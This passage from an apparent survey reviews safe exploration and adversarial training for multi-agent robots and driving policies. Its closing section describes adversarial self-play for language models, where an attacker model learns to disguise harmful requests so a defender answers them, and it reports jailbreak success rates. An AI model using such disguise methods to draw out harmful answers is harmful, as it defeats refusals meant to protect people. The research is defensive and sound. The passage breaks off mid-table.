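| Rovers, two needed per point, against constrained MAPPO | 6 | Collision | 2 | Much higher reward, slightly higher cost |
| Rovers, four needed per point, against constrained MAPPO | 6 | Collision | Higher than 2 | Higher reward, similar cost |
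| Race to a landmark, against constrained MAPPO | 3, plus an opponent | Collision | – | Similar reward; the team-constraint version learned in about half the steps |
| Reaching a landmark or catching an opponent, against constrained MAPPO | 3, plus an opponent | Collision | – | More reliable performance |
| Four-legged body, against constrained MAPPO | 2, each moving four joints | Falling over or nearing a wall | 5 | Higher reward, lower cost |
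| Two-legged body, against constrained MAPPO | 2, each moving three joints | Nearing a moving bomb | 20 | Higher reward, lower cost |

Team constraints gave better results than individual ones as the number of rovers grew, but made no clear difference in the two games where constrained agents had stood still. For a fair comparison, each agent's individual threshold was the team's threshold divided by the number of agents.

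The experiments also support the argument against policy entropy. With six rovers and a threshold of 2, constrained MAPPO with a policy entropy reward performed worst. Its agents never met the limit, so their multipliers kept growing.

The rover thresholds are very loose. An episode lasts at most 80 steps, so if the team's cost is 0 or 1 on each step, as in the formal definition, a threshold of 75 permits an unsafe event on almost every step. These tests therefore left far more room for exploration than a limit of one collision in a hundred episodes would.

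### What "up to 50%" measures

According to the abstract, E2C reduces unsafe behaviours by up to 50%. This figure matches the rover comparison with unconstrained MAPPO. MAPPO lacks both E2C's cost limit and its novelty bonus, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

A cost limit could produce such a reduction by itself. Suppose an unconstrained team collides 40 times per episode and the designer sets the limit at 20. Any method that just meets the limit halves collisions, and a limit of 10 would give a 75% reduction.

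The comparisons with constrained MAPPO isolate the bonus's effect better, because both teams have a cost limit. In the rover tests, E2C achieved a higher task reward, while its cost was similar to that of constrained MAPPO without policy entropy in one case and slightly higher in the other. The higher reward is still useful, since a team that avoids collisions by doing nothing has no practical value. In the locomotion tests, the bonus came with both higher reward and lower cost, which is the best evidence in the study that exploration itself can improve safety. However, those tests involve two agents controlling one body, so they provide little evidence about collisions between separate robots.

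A further test, which Aydeniz and colleagues do not report, could give a team the bonus without the cost limit. If the team had more collisions than unconstrained MAPPO, the bonus would be making agents less safe and the constraint would be counteracting that effect. Fewer collisions would mean that varied experience alone was making the team safer.

The short conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), repeats the 50% figure. Its own experiments cover two of the small games and compare E2C with constrained MAPPO, again over ten runs. E2C performed better overall, and the version with team constraints did best in one game.

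### Protecting the team's return

Even without a safety limit, the size of the bonus is hard to choose. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a large bonus can overwhelm the task reward and make coordination collapse, while a small one may leave rare strategies undiscovered. Their method reduces the bonus as the team's return improves. It also gives a smaller share of the bonus to agents whose novelty signal is noisy, for example because their experience depends on what their teammates do.

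Both adjustments could make dangers harder to find. Some collisions happen only once the robots are fast and competent, which is when this schedule reduces exploration. An agent whose experience depends heavily on its teammates may also be the most likely to meet dangers that several agents create together.

*EFXplorer* takes a different approach. In Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, the team explores as much as it can without falling below the performance it has already reached:

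$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i J^i_{\text{novelty}}(\pi^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\hat\pi).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is a reference policy, such as the one before the latest update. Each agent also has an exploration budget $z_i$, which acts as a target for how much novelty it should collect. At every step the algorithm calculates

$$B_i = \min\bigl\{A_R(s,\mathbf{a}),\; S_i\bigr\}.$$

The first term, task progress, is how much the joint action improves the team's return over the reference policy's average. The second term, the exploration surplus, is the novelty the agent can expect from now on minus its remaining budget. The smaller term determines the update.

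Suppose A can enter an unfamiliar aisle that would give it a surplus of 2 but delay a delivery, making task progress −0.5. Task progress is the smaller term, so the update makes this action less likely despite its novelty. On A's usual route, task progress might be 0.2 and the surplus −0.6. The surplus is now the smaller term, so the update encourages A to find more novelty. Taking the minimum prevents a large bonus from compensating for the late delivery, as it could in a weighted sum.

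The algorithm looks at recent runs whose return beat a moving reference level and selects the one with the most total novelty. It then moves each agent's budget part of the way towards the amount of novelty that agent collected in that run. If agent A's budget is 1, it collected 2 in the selected run and the update rate is 0.3, its new budget is 1.3. If no run qualifies, the budgets stay the same.

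The algorithm measures novelty by travel time. It learns how long an agent typically takes to get from one state to another, and the bonus is the shortest such time from any state the agent visited earlier in the episode. The algorithm uses each agent's own state, such as its position, because travel times between joint states proved too hard to estimate.

Son and colleagues tested *EFXplorer* on simulated battles, navigation and tasks such as moving a heavy package, mostly with five runs per method. In a battle of five soldiers against six, it won 60% of the time after 20 million steps. Its return was 0.80, compared with about 0.30 for MAPPO with a simple weighted bonus, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed reference. In two other tasks, the weighted bonus did equally well on average, and *EFXplorer* was slightly faster. In a chasing game, *EFXplorer* reached a return of 0.8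 after 11.25 million steps, compared with 11.70 million for the weighted bonus. When four agents had to turn a wheel, it took 2.25 million steps, compared with 2.61 million. Training *EFXplorer* took about 1.7 times as long as training standard MAPPO.

The adaptive budget accounts for part of the gain. In the package task, the return was 1.07 with it and 0.80 with budgets fixed at their starting values.

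*EFXplorer* protects the team's return but sets no limit on harm. One of its tasks closely resembles the warehouse junction. Eight agents, four at each end, have to pass through a corridor wide enough for two. Each collision subtracts 1.5 from the task reward, and an agent earns 0.5 for every step it spends at its goal. A collision that gets an agent to its goal four steps sooner adds 2 and subtracts 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. A policy with more collisions can therefore satisfy the constraint on return if it is fast enough. Son and colleagues leave safety constraints for future work.

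They also tested a similar method from safety research, which judges earlier steps by the worst later moment in a run. In the package task, teams trained this way made no progress because the method treated every temporary loss of task progress as a violation. Like the robots that stay in their corridors, these teams could not learn without short setbacks.

### Novelty for the team and influence between agents

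E2C and *EFXplorer* calculate novelty for each agent separately. Suppose robots A and B can each be in 20 positions in a warehouse, which makes 400 combinations. Each robot can visit all 20 of its positions without both ever being at the edge of the junction at the same time, because visiting every position individually does not require any particular combination.

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026), a later paper by three of the E2C researchers, reports experiments that showed this weakness. The experiments used the rovers again, but without safety costs. In the hardest version, the whole team of three to six rovers had to observe a single distant target together. Rovers with individual novelty bonuses crowded into the same regions and failed.

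Their alternative compares an agent's current observation with its previous one, as if the agent had stayed still while its teammates moved. The algorithm uses the team's combined observations to decide how close two situations must be to count as similar. It then counts how many of the agent's remembered observations are similar to its current one, $n_{\text{now}}$, and to its previous one, $n_{\text{before}}$. The bonus is

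$$b_i = \log\Bigl(1 + e^{\,\psi(n_{\text{before}}+1) - \psi(n_{\text{now}}+1)}\Bigr),$$

with a maximum of 5, where $\psi$ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm. If A moves from a situation with ten similar memories to one with a single similar memory, the bonus is 2.06. The reverse move earns 0.14. Teams with this bonus solved the single-target task, in results averaged over ten runs. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer expect the estimates to become less accurate as teams grow.

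Individual bonuses failed when all the rovers had to observe a target at once. Such a target resembles a danger that arises only when several robots are in particular places, which suggests that individual bonuses could miss these dangers too.

Rewarding the team for every new combination of positions can leave most of the warehouse unexplored. If A and B each shuffle among eight neighbouring positions, they have 64 combinations, enough to produce a new one on each of 50 steps. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, observed this problem with two agents in a pair of rooms, where one agent has to stand on a switch to hold the door open for the other. Agents that maximised the entropy of their joint state scored well without exploring the rooms together.

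Maximizing the mixture entropy gave better coverage. This measure pools the places that all agents visit and captures how evenly the visits are spread, so agents can raise it by dividing the area between them. Pretraining with this objective also helped them learn a later task faster, whereas separate entropy objectives for each agent did harm when episodes were short. These results come from four runs.

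Dividing the area may be the wrong strategy for finding collisions, though. If robot A always explores the north of the warehouse and robot B the south, they cover every position but never meet.

Other methods reward agents for affecting one another. Hao and colleagues describe bonuses for actions that change what teammates do, where they can go or what reward they receive. Such a bonus would attract robots to the junction, where A's move affects B more than it would in an empty corridor. However, A could earn the same bonus whether its move makes B wait or makes B crash into it.

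One method in the survey by Hao and colleagues rewards joint actions whose result differs from what the same actions would produce in sequence. At the junction, A and B can advance safely one after the other, but they collide if they advance together, so the bonus would be high for the collision. To learn the effects of separate actions, trainers have to disable some agents. Hao and colleagues consider this unrealistic in the real world, but it is easy in many simulators.

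Designers can also shrink the search by specifying which features matter. If the bonus records only whether each robot is at the edge of a junction, ten robots have 1,024 combinations instead of about $10^{13}$. This requires the designers to know in advance that junctions are important.

### Whether wider coverage reaches danger

Some evidence suggests that rewarding novelty can lead agents into danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) studied a single agent playing Atari games and used a network's prediction errors to measure how unfamiliar each screen was. The paper reports that once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and moved between laser gates. This may be because such states are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in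 the agent's experience.

This is encouraging because the agent repeatedly practised near misses. But the observation is informal, with no count of how often the agent visited these places or died there. The agent also had no cost limit to discourage such visits.

Much of the theory does not address safety limits. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) explicitly assumes that there are no unsafe behaviours or dangerous states. The mathematical condition is ergodicity, which roughly means that no action has permanent consequences, so it fails if a collision can destroy a robot.

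The E2C experiments do not settle this question either, because they report average cost rather than how often agents entered dangerous situations. An average of ten collisions could come from a team that had ten dangerous encounters and collided in all of them, or from a team that had a thousand and escaped most of them. The team with a thousand encounters would have had far more practice at escaping.

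The two quantities to measure are the number of dangerous visits per episode, $v$, and the expected harm per visit, $h$. If all harm comes from these visits, a cost threshold $d$ requires

$$v\,h \le d.$$

A limit on collisions allows robots the least practice when they need it most, before they have learned to avoid each other. Robots that move at random collide in one of every nine steps that they spend at the edge together. With a threshold of 0.01 collisions per episode, they can spend an average of only 0.09 such steps there per episode, or about 90 steps and ten collisions in 1,000 episodes. Once they have learned to collide on only 1% of these steps, the same threshold permits one such step per episode.

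Even uniform exploration would exceed this limit at first. An 80-step episode spread evenly over 400 combinations of positions would visit each combination 0.2 times on average and cause about 0.022 collisions, more than twice the threshold. The multiplier would then steer the robots away from the junction. A looser threshold during training would allow more visits but also more collisions.

Each visit also takes a lot of computing time, because uniform exploration reaches the meeting only once in 400 steps. For a danger that requires ten robots to be in exact positions, it would take about $10^{13}$ steps. A simulator that can restore states could start an episode at the junction. Novelty bonuses are therefore better suited to discovering an unsuspected danger than to practising it, because once a team has met one, trainers can save the state and start later episodes from it.

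## Training other agents to create danger

A novelty bonus sends robots wherever their observations are unusual, whether or not anything can go wrong there. Trainers can search for danger more directly by training another robot as an adversary to make the learner struggle or fail. For example, robot B could earn reward whenever the learner, robot A, loses reward. B would then learn when to advance, wait or back up to make A fail, and A would learn to cope with the situations B creates.

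### A game between learner and adversary

In the simplest version, the adversary's reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed. If $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\; J_R(\pi,\nu).$$

The learner looks for the policy that does best against whichever adversary hurts it most.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) used this objective to train simulated bodies to balance, walk, hop and swim. They wanted policies that would still work if a robot's weight or the floor's friction differed from the simulator's settings, and reasoned that such differences act like extra forces. Their adversary therefore pushes on chosen points of the body, such as a walker's feet.

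The two agents take turns training, the learner against a fixed adversary for a number of updates and then the adversary against a fixed learner. If the adversary never changed, the learner could overfit to one pattern of pushes. The designer sets a limit on the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, the learner's training is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, training concentrates on worse and worse outcomes, until the adversary is strong enough to make the task impossible.

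Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. In the four harder tasks, policies trained with an adversary had a higher average return than those trained without one, even when nothing pushed the body during the test. The best policies trained with an adversary scored 7% to 8% higher than the best trained without one in two of these tasks, and about 1% lower in the other two. Training with an adversary also helped policies cope with changes in mass and friction. All of these tests measured reward, and none measured safety separately.

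Later researchers found the game hard to solve. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), training can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both agents for varied behaviour and uses limits on their rationality as a curriculum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) has one player commit to a strategy before the other responds, instead of both choosing at once.

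Other work changed what the agents optimise. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a risk-averse version that measures risk by how much several value estimates disagree. The paper's own adversary looks for violations of safety rules written in formal logic, so there are fewer reward functions to tune.

B's reward matters at the junction too. If B earns whatever A loses, it can do well by parking in the junction and delaying every delivery, which teaches A nothing about collisions. If B instead earns the safety cost, A maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$ while B maximises $J_C$. This game is no longer zero-sum, because a late delivery hurts A without helping B, so guarantees for zero-sum games need not hold.

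### How an adversary directs the search

An adversary explores in a directed way because it chooses what to try next based on what has given the learner trouble before. Pinto and colleagues give an example in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then has to speed up to stay under the pole, and it may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

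An agent trained to create danger can cause it far more often than one that acts at random. In the earlier example, two robots with five moves each collide only after three exact joint actions in a row. Suppose that A's current policy makes its required move with probability 0.8 each time, so it completes its part in 51% of attempts. The robots then collide about once in 244 attempts if B moves at random, but in 51% of attempts once B has learned its three moves.

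B still has to experience the collision once before it can learn to repeat it. If the collision also needs three particular moves from robot C, and the adversary controls both B and C, random play produces the collision only about once in 30,500 attempts. An adversary that also earns reward for near misses can cause a collision sooner, because it can learn from the near misses before the first collision.

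The learner's habits also limit the search. If A made each of its three moves only 2% of the time, even a perfect adversary would cause the collision just once in 125,000 attempts. The search therefore concentrates on failures the learner is likely to take part in. As A becomes faster and more confident, its habits change, and an adversary that keeps training can find the dangers they bring.

Unlike the tests with reweighted background vehicles, adversarial training usually does not correct for how rare hostile behaviour is, so A prepares for a warehouse in which B is always hostile.

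### Regret and dangers with no escape

With a reversed reward, B earns as much from a collision that A could not have avoided as from one that A could have avoided. Unavoidable collisions are often easier to cause, so B can learn to cause more of them. A learns little from these collisions because every action leads to the same penalty, so trainers want B to create scenarios in which A can avoid a collision.

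Limiting the adversary's strength helps only if the designer knows the right limit. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a simulated hopping robot, raising the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training rounds. Once the adversary was as strong as the robot, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

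Their method, PAIRED, changes what the adversary earns. It adds a comparison agent, called the antagonist, that attempts the same scenarios as the learner. The adversary's reward is the regret, which is the difference between their returns:

$$\text{Regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{learner}).$$

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the learner to reduce it. The table below applies this to three situations at the junction, with a return of 1 for an escape and 0 for a collision.

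| Situation | Learner escapes | Antagonist escapes | Reward for causing failures | Reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B stays in its corridor | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B advances at moderate speed | 30% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B arrives at top speed, too late for A to stop | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

An adversary that earns reward for failures prefers the hopeless situation. With regret, it prefers the one from which A could learn to escape.

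Regret can also create a curriculum. If rewards are higher for finishing quickly, the antagonist earns more in easier scenarios, so regret tends to be highest in the easiest scenario that the learner still fails. Once the learner masters that scenario, the adversary has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner's policy minimises worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the learner. Such a policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, if a single policy can do this and every success earns clearly more than any failure. Training several agents together doesn't always reach an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee this result in practice.

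The main tests of PAIRED used mazes in which the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the learner's starting point. In an unseen, hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners trained against an ordinary adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. These results, from five training runs per method, show that an adversary trained to maximise regret creates useful difficulty, but the tests did not involve collisions or other agents.

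A weak antagonist is a problem for safety because, if neither agent has found the escape from a dangerous situation, the regret is zero and the adversary moves on, as it would if there were no escape. Luck can also make regret too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the learner's average. Suppose each agent gets five attempts and escapes by chance 20% of the time. The antagonist's best attempt then succeeds 67% of the time, so the average regret is 0.47 even though the agents are equally skilled. Gros and colleagues' restart method needs no antagonist because it compares the learner with its own best earlier results.

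PAIRED trains three agents but keeps only one for later use. The adversary's choices can change at every step, so it could also control another robot, such as B. When the learner is a team, however, trainers have to decide how many of its robots to replace in the comparison. Suppose A can escape B only by backing up, and C is so close behind A that it has to back up in the same step. If the antagonist replaces A while C keeps its old policy, the antagonist hits C and the regret is zero. A comparison team that replaces both robots can find the joint escape, but trainers then have to train a second team, which may also take a long time to discover the right joint action.

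### A curriculum of solvable crashes

Driving researchers have tested solvable scenarios with simulated collisions. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used 480 nine-second traffic scenes from Waymo's public driving records, 382 for training and 98 for testing. The adversary in its method, AlignADV, is a network that predicts how a surrounding car might move. The network generates 32 possible paths for one car, and the program picks one that is both plausible and likely to hit the learner, given how the learner currently drives.

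Mei and colleagues define a scenario $\phi'$ as solvable if at least one policy reaches a minimum safe return in it:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi,\phi') \ge \delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

Nobody can check every policy in $\Pi$, so they test each scenario with a hand-written expert driver. A scenario passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. They then fine-tune the network with direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training that takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. They prefer paths that the expert survives or, if it survives none in a scene, those on which it gets further.

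The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the remaining paths were still dangerous. The original 606 were only 4% of the total, but they averaged more than one per scene, so a program that picks the path most likely to cause a collision from a set of 32 may often pick an unsolvable one.

The expert can misjudge whether a scenario is solvable. It knows exactly where every other car will go, so it may escape from situations that would trap a driver with ordinary sensors. But it can only brake for threats from the front or side, accelerate away from threats behind if the road ahead is clear, and otherwise steer along its route. A scenario in which swerving is the only escape would therefore probably count as unsolvable.

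AlignADV also chooses which scenarios the learner practises. A second network predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the current policy will succeed in a scenario, and the scenario's weight in training is

$$W = 1 - \hat p.$$

Each scenario's weight is the learner's predicted chance of failure, so a predicted success rate of 90% gives a weight of 0.1 and a rate of 20% gives 0.8. An impossible scenario would get the highest weight, so the rule works only if the generator rarely produces one. The prediction relies partly on a behavioural fingerprint, a record of what the policy does in 149 standard traffic situations. Prediction takes much less computation than simulating every scenario again after each round of training. The predictor was right 73% of the time, and in the 10% of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure, the learner failed 88.5% of the time.

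The table compares four ways of training the same kind of driving policy. In replay training, the other cars only repeat their recorded movements. Plain adversarial training uses CAT, an earlier method that looks for likely collisions without checking whether the learner could avoid them.

| Training | Crashes in normal tests | Crashes in adversarial tests | Route completed in normal tests | Steps until normal crashes fell below 16% |
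|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% | Never |
| Plain adversarial | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% | 950,002 |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% | 692,842 |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% | 564,274 |

Compared with plain adversarial training, the full method cut crashes by 26% in normal tests and by 12% in adversarial ones. The 26% reduction amounts to about four fewer crashes in a test set of 98 scenes.

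The full method also reached the 16% mark in 59% of the steps that plain training needed. Plain training finished at 15.95% after a million steps, so it passed the mark only just before the end, and a slightly higher mark could have made the difference much smaller. The full method needed 32% fewer steps to reach an average route completion of 75%.

Solvability alone accounts for 1.2 points of the 4.2-point drop in the crash rate in normal tests, and that 1.2 points is less than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenarios by predicted success accounts for the other 3 points. Choosing them by a fixed difficulty score or by the learner's past results gave about the same crash rate as random choice in normal tests, and a higher crash rate than random choice in adversarial tests.

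Even the best policy crashed in nearly one in eight ordinary scenes, so the study can compare ways of training a simple driving policy but cannot show how safe commercial vehicles are. It also uses only one learner and one altered car at a time, so it does not cover dangers that several other vehicles create together.

### Keeping the attacks realistic

Even an attack that the learner can escape may be one that no real driver would make. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* that generators rewarded only for collisions can produce cars that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns. Practice against such cars can leave the learner too cautious around real ones. One remedy, described in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), is to give the adversary part of the learner's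 reward so that its disturbances stay moderate.

Nie and colleagues instead let the designer adjust the balance after training. Their generator, SAGE, starts from two copies of the same network. They fine-tune one to favour aggressive paths and the other to favour realistic ones, and then average the two networks' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{aggressive}}.$$

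Here $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1, not a penalty multiplier. Raising it makes the altered car more aggressive without any retraining. It does not trade obedience to the road map for aggression, because fine-tuning ranks any path that stays within the map's limits above any path that does not.

CAT caused a collision in 95% of scenes against a car that repeated its recorded route, and SAGE's most aggressive setting did so in 76%. SAGE's paths were much more plausible, with a penalty of 1.1 for crossing road lines, compared with 9.1 for CAT.

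In *Adv-BMT*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) choose when and at what angle a new car hits the learner's car. A network trained on ordinary traffic then generates the new car's movements backwards from the crash to the start of the scene. Simple rules reject cars that barely move or turn too sharply. Adding one such crash to each of 500 training scenes lowered the collision rate from 14% to 11% in tests on ordinary recorded scenes, and from 30% to 25% in tests on generated crash scenes. The new car is certain to hit a learner that follows its original route, but the method does not check whether a different route would have avoided the crash.

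Recordings of real crashes can also show what dangerous driving looks like. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted the movements of 385 road users from 144 surveillance videos of crashes, leaving out crashes that nobody could have avoided. They used these movements to refine a measure of how closely a path resembles unsafe behaviour, and added the measure to CAT and to another generator, SEAL. On average across seven kinds of test, the share of drives that learners completed successfully rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. Most of the gain came from learners staying on the road more often, since crash rates changed by less than one percentage point.

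### Overfitting to one attacker

A learner trained against a single kind of adversary may learn only how to beat that adversary. Nie and colleagues checked for this by testing each driving policy against attacks from three generators, including one that follows fixed rules. The table gives the collision rates.

| Policy trained with | Tested on SAGE attacks | Tested on CAT attacks | Tested on rule-based attacks |
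|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based adversary | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

Each generator's attacks caused the fewest collisions for the policy that had trained on them. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but CAT's policy clearly did worse when the attacker changed. Its collision rate was 29.8% against its own generator and 38.9% against the rule-based one. SAGE's policy had similar rates in all three tests. Still, every policy trained with an adversary did better against unfamiliar attackers than the policy trained on recorded traffic, so part of what they learned carried over.

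Stoler and colleagues also tested their policies against several generators but did not find the same pattern. Policies trained with SEAL succeeded slightly more often against CAT's attacks than policies trained with CAT did. Stoler and colleagues measured successful drives, which also require staying on the road, so the two studies are not directly comparable. In both studies, a policy's score against its own training adversary is a poor measure of its safety, and tests against unfamiliar adversaries are more informative.

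Varying the adversary can reduce overfitting. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a fictitious self-play scheme in which one model learns the most damaging disturbances and another learns to reproduce the average of the first model's past strategies. Training against this mixture makes the learner less likely to forget how to handle old attacks while adapting to new ones.

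An adversary can also adapt to the learner's most recent driving. When Liu and colleagues replaced fixed crash scenes with adaptive attacks, collisions in generated crash scenes fell from 25% to 22% with their own method, Adv-BMT, and from 29% to 22% with CAT. The methods tied in these scenes once both could adapt, although Adv-BMT had generated the scenes.

### Forgetting ordinary situations

Training against hostile agents can also make a learner worse at its ordinary task. A robot trained this way may wait in its corridor because it expects every other robot to attack, and it may forget how to drive well when nothing threatens it.

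Nie and colleagues found signs of this excessive caution. In tests on SAGE's attacks, the policy trained with the rule-based adversary crashed less often than the policy trained on recorded traffic (33% of scenes versus 44%), but it drove about a third slower and completed less of its route on average (50% versus 62%). The policy trained with SAGE had the lowest collision rate, drove slightly faster than the one trained on recorded traffic and completed 69% of its route.

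In the study by Stoler and colleagues, adversarial training replaced one kind of failure with another. Learners trained without an adversary crashed in 39.0% of tests and left the road in 24.9%. Those trained with CAT crashed in only 28.5% but left the road in 34.7%, so the success rate hardly changed. In one of the study's examples, a policy trained with SEAL reacted to a merging car by swerving into a different vehicle. Another generator, GOOSE, made learners worse overall, and they succeeded in 43.5% of unaltered scenes, compared with 49.8% for learners trained without an adversary.

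The usual remedy is to keep ordinary situations in training and introduce attacks gradually. SAGE's curriculum slowly makes attacks more aggressive and more frequent, and its policy also did best overall in replays of recorded traffic. Liu and colleagues trained on equal numbers of ordinary and crash scenes. AlignADV starts with no newly generated attacks and raises their share to nine in ten episodes by halfway through training. It also keeps the recorded scenes in its library and gives them more weight again if the learner seems likely to fail in them.

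### Constrained teams under disturbance

Only one vehicle learns in the driving studies. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested whether training a team of agents under a cost limit already protects it against hostile disturbances. They used four constrained learning algorithms on simulated locomotion, object handling with robot hands, and driving through an intersection. After training, they slightly altered what some agents observed and measured the effect on the team's safety cost and reward.

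Disturbances chosen to cause harm raised the safety cost of the constrained policies under all four algorithms, often with no loss of reward. An operator who monitored only the team's task performance could therefore miss the problem. In an object-handling task, one algorithm's policy had no safety cost in normal operation or under random noise, but it did under targeted disturbance, so random testing would not have revealed the weakness.

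Zhu and colleagues suggest that the constraints may contribute to the weakness, because agents that depend on one another to stay within a shared limit behave more predictably. They also show that undisturbed teammates can, in principle, offset some of the harm. The cost generally rose as more agents were disturbed. In their theoretical analysis, the upper bound on the immediate increase in cost grows with the square of the number of disturbed agents and linearly with the size of each disturbance.

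These are worst-case tests, since they assume full knowledge of the team's policies. But a cost limit covers only the situations that occur in training, so a team can satisfy it without learning to cope when a teammate misreads its surroundings. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing predicted with observed safety cost during operation, and extending robust training methods for single agents to handle coordinated disturbances of a team. They did not train such a defence, so their study does not show how much safer it would make a constrained team.

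## Language models trained against an attacking model

Adversarial training also works with language models instead of robots. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often still get a harmful answer by rewording the request. Researchers therefore train one model, the attacker, to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model, the defender. A third model, the judge, scores each exchange, and the attacker and defender both learn from the scores.

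### The game and its scores

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this game Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a seed request, trying to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what is being requested. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.

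In the terms of reinforcement learning, the attacker's state is the seed request and its action is the whole prompt it writes. That prompt is the defender's state, and the defender's action is its answer, which ends the episode. The judge labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and loses that amount if it does the opposite. The attacker receives the defender's total with the sign reversed. If both amounts are 1, the scores are:

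| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything, just as the warehouse robots could avoid every collision by never moving. Both players also receive smaller rewards for using the required format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the seed.

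A safety-relevant state in this game is a prompt that the defender might answer harmfully. Plain harmful requests seldom meet this definition, but disguised ones often do. Before this training, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 2.7% of the plain harmful requests in one benchmark and 86.4% of the disguised ones in another. Disguised requests are dangerous but rare in ordinary conversations. Unlike some meetings at the junction, they are always solvable, because the defender can refuse.

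### Fixed attacks and attacks that keep changing

The usual procedure is to collect attacks on a finished model and then train the model to resist them. Jaques (2025), one of the Self-RedTeam researchers, argues in a talk on that work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, that this keeps finding the same few weaknesses and leaves the model open to new attacks. If the attacker and defender learn together, an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it, so the attacker has to find different ones.

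Liu and colleagues compared training on fixed attacks with self-play, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model trained on fixed attacks gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, a public benchmark, versus 37.2% for the model trained through self-play. On a set of well-known jailbreak prompts, the rates were similar (10.4% and 10.6%).

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using its own method, AdvGame, which has separate models for attack and defence. Disguised requests succeeded against the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 69.6% of the time. Training against an unchanging attacker cut this to 16.6%, and training against one that kept learning cut it to 8.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came without a learning attacker, although the unchanging attacker still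 wrote new prompts throughout training, which provided more variety than a fixed list.

### Self-RedTeam's results and later tests

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played both roles and reasoned privately before each move. The table gives results before and after training. A separate automated attacker carried out the attacks over several turns, using 50 harmful requests.

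| Model | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Attacks over several turns that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
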